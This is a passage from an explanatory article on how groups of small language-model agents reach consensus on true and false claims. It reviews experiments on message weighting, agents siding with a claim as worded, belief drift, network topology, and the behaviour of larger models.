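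The message weights were accurate, but the leanings differed between claims. The leaning h averaged 0.94 on the 17 claims used for the measurements, but was between 0.16 and 0.55 on the four claims that the groups discussed. When Fukushima put each claim's own leaning into the rule, the rule reproduced the wrong outcomes. A smaller problem was that groups change slowly near the threshold, so eight rounds were too few to locate it.

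An agent with a leaning of 0.16 to 0.55 is right 54 to 63% of the time on its own, an accuracy advantage of 0.04 to 0.13. This is similar to the farmers' position. A secret ballot of many such agents would probably have been right on all four claims, but discussion reversed the result because wrong messages influenced agents more than correct ones.

Suppose an agent reads eight messages, four on each side. With the average measured leaning, it gives the right answer 53% of the time. With the leanings on the four discussed claims, it is right only 35 to 44% of the time, so an evenly split group moves towards the wrong answer. Even a 75% majority can shrink, because on the claim with the weakest leaning, an agent that reads six right messages and two wrong ones is right only about 73% of the time.

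Mossel and colleagues' guarantee that announcements are never less accurate than private signals applies only when agents follow a rule that treats the two answers alike. The language models didn't follow such a rule, and their announcements became far less accurate than their signals.

### Siding with whatever the claim asserts

Nearly all the claims in the measurements were false, so a wrong message usually affirmed the claim. The agents might have favored falsehoods, or they might have tended to agree with whatever claim they were given. To distinguish these explanations, Fukushima rewrote each of the four discussed claims as its negation.

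The groups again sided with the claim as worded, which was now the right answer. On average, 98 to 100% of agents ended up right with the new wording, compared with 0 to 43% with the original wording. Groups that discussed three true claims also moved to the right answer from every starting split, even when only one agent in eight began with it. With this model, a false rumour therefore has an advantage over its denial just because it is phrased as an assertion.

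El and colleagues found a similar one-sidedness in their Llama groups. The share choosing one of the two answer labels fell from 39% to 16% over eight rounds, although that label was correct on exactly half the questions.

Fukushima repeated the procedure with qwen3:8b, another model of the same size, and this time the predictions held. For most claims, either answer could win, depending on how many agents started with the right one. On one claim, the predicted tipping point was about 70%. The right answer won at most 30% of runs when 62.5% or fewer of the agents started with it, and at least 90% when 87.5% did. On another claim, the tipping point was below 21%, and the right answer always won when only 37.5% of agents started with it. In a further test with eight claims and two reading limits, the predicted type of outcome was correct in 15 of 16 cases.

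Unlike llama3.1:8b, qwen3:8b did not consistently side with the claim. Its groups rejected one true claim whenever fewer than 62.5% of agents initially accepted it. An initial majority can therefore lose with either model, but for different reasons. The size of that majority does little to predict the outcome unless one also knows which way the model leans on the claim.

Measurements on single agents may not always predict group behaviour so well. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied groups choosing between two words, with no right answer. One example, from City St George's summary of the work, *More different when AI agents work together study suggests*, is the pair "straight" and "gay". Individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more moved towards "gay". The group size at which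 the outcome became practically certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

### Does the network matter?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, studied eight language models that announced degrees of belief. The models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. In most of the 73,080 exchanges, a model saw a record of itself giving one percentage for a statement, then saw a peer's percentage, and gave a new one. The 45 statements included 15 true ones and 15 common myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory.

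If agents averaged, each new number would lie between the agent's old number and its peer's. Depending on the model, 22 to 68% of new numbers fell outside that range. These percentages are somewhat inflated because the two numbers were equal in one pair out of seven, so any change counted, and because the models also changed their numbers when no peer had spoken. Counting only changes that went against this spontaneous drift lowers the range to 4 to 38%. When the two numbers were at least 30 points apart, 5 to 24% of updates moved away from the peer's number, which no weighted average can do.

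Averaging also implies that when two people listen to each other equally, their average belief stays constant, but the models' average belief drifted. The smallest model's average rose by about 23 points per exchange on true statements and 25 on false ones, so it was agreeing with everything. Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds. The table shows the groups' final belief in two false statements for five of the larger models.

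| Model | Drift per exchange, true statements | Drift per exchange, false statements | Final belief in the false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +10 points | −2 points | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7 points | −3 points | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | +5 points | −8 points | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +11 points | −4 points | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +19 points | −9 points | 14% |

The groups' final beliefs depended much more on the model than on the network. The final belief in false statements differed by at most 11 points among complete, ring, star and small-world networks, but by up to 82 points between models. Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents on 27 random networks, using the responses measured on the real models. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average belief. For four of the eight models, the simulated groups came to believe the false statements.

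Wording affected the simulated Qwen2.5-7B agents more than the presence of committed agents did. The final average belief across several statements was 76% when the agents phrased their messages neutrally and 48% when they phrased them assertively. Dhayalkar fixed up to 10% of the agents at 95% belief in the true answer, but this moved the final average by at most 15 points and mostly just prevented the others from agreeing. In the averaging model, by contrast, a single stubborn person eventually converts everyone.

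The result about networks is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Each agent heard only one neighbour per round, so it never faced a majority, and a hub had no more information than anyone else. The simulations also assigned starting beliefs at random across large networks. In the averaging model, too, connectivity on such networks mainly affects how fast people agree and hardly affects what they agree on. Dhayalkar's measurements do, however, contradict the assumption that a group's starting beliefs determine its final one. The two smallest models reached the same average belief whether it started at 30% or 70%.

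Other experiments found that the network had some effect. On one question, El and colleagues report that all four runs on a random network kept the initial majority, while all four on a square lattice reversed it, though they say such cases are uncommon. On one claim in Fukushima's qwen3:8b groups, a smaller share of agents had to be right for the correct answer to win when agents read fewer sources.

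### Larger and newer models

Most of these findings come from models with at most 9 billion parameters. Fukushima also tested llama3.3:70b, but only one agent at a time. The model showed no detectable tendency to give affirming messages more weight, although the margin of error was wide. Before reading any messages, it rejected all four of the original false claims every time and accepted three of the four corrected versions every time. Discussion can do little to improve or worsen the answers of agents that are already this certain, at least on easy claims.

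El and colleagues ran groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6-sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their rule, fitted to these agents, predicted the next round's announcements on maths problems with 80% accuracy, about the same as for the small models. When predicting whole runs, it was 67% accurate, compared with 71% for a simpler rule in which every agent follows the average opinion of the whole group. Including the network of ties therefore did not improve long-range predictions on these problems. El and colleagues used only one network and one run per question, and they did not measure how often the groups ended up right.

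These agents also had to answer without reasoning first. Current models that can reason would rarely be unsure about such problems, so weak private signals would arise mainly on much harder questions. Nobody has shown whether copies of a strong model share their errors on those questions as much as copies of a small model do.

Stronger models may be more inclined to follow a majority. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) had agents choose between equally good options and measured how strongly they favored the more popular one. According to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, more capable models could coordinate in groups of 1,000 or more. If these models behave the same way on questions with a right answer, both a correct lead and a shared mistake would spread further. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial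 intelligence is more effective at building consensus* describes a follow-up by the same team in which groups of individually well-coordinated agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.
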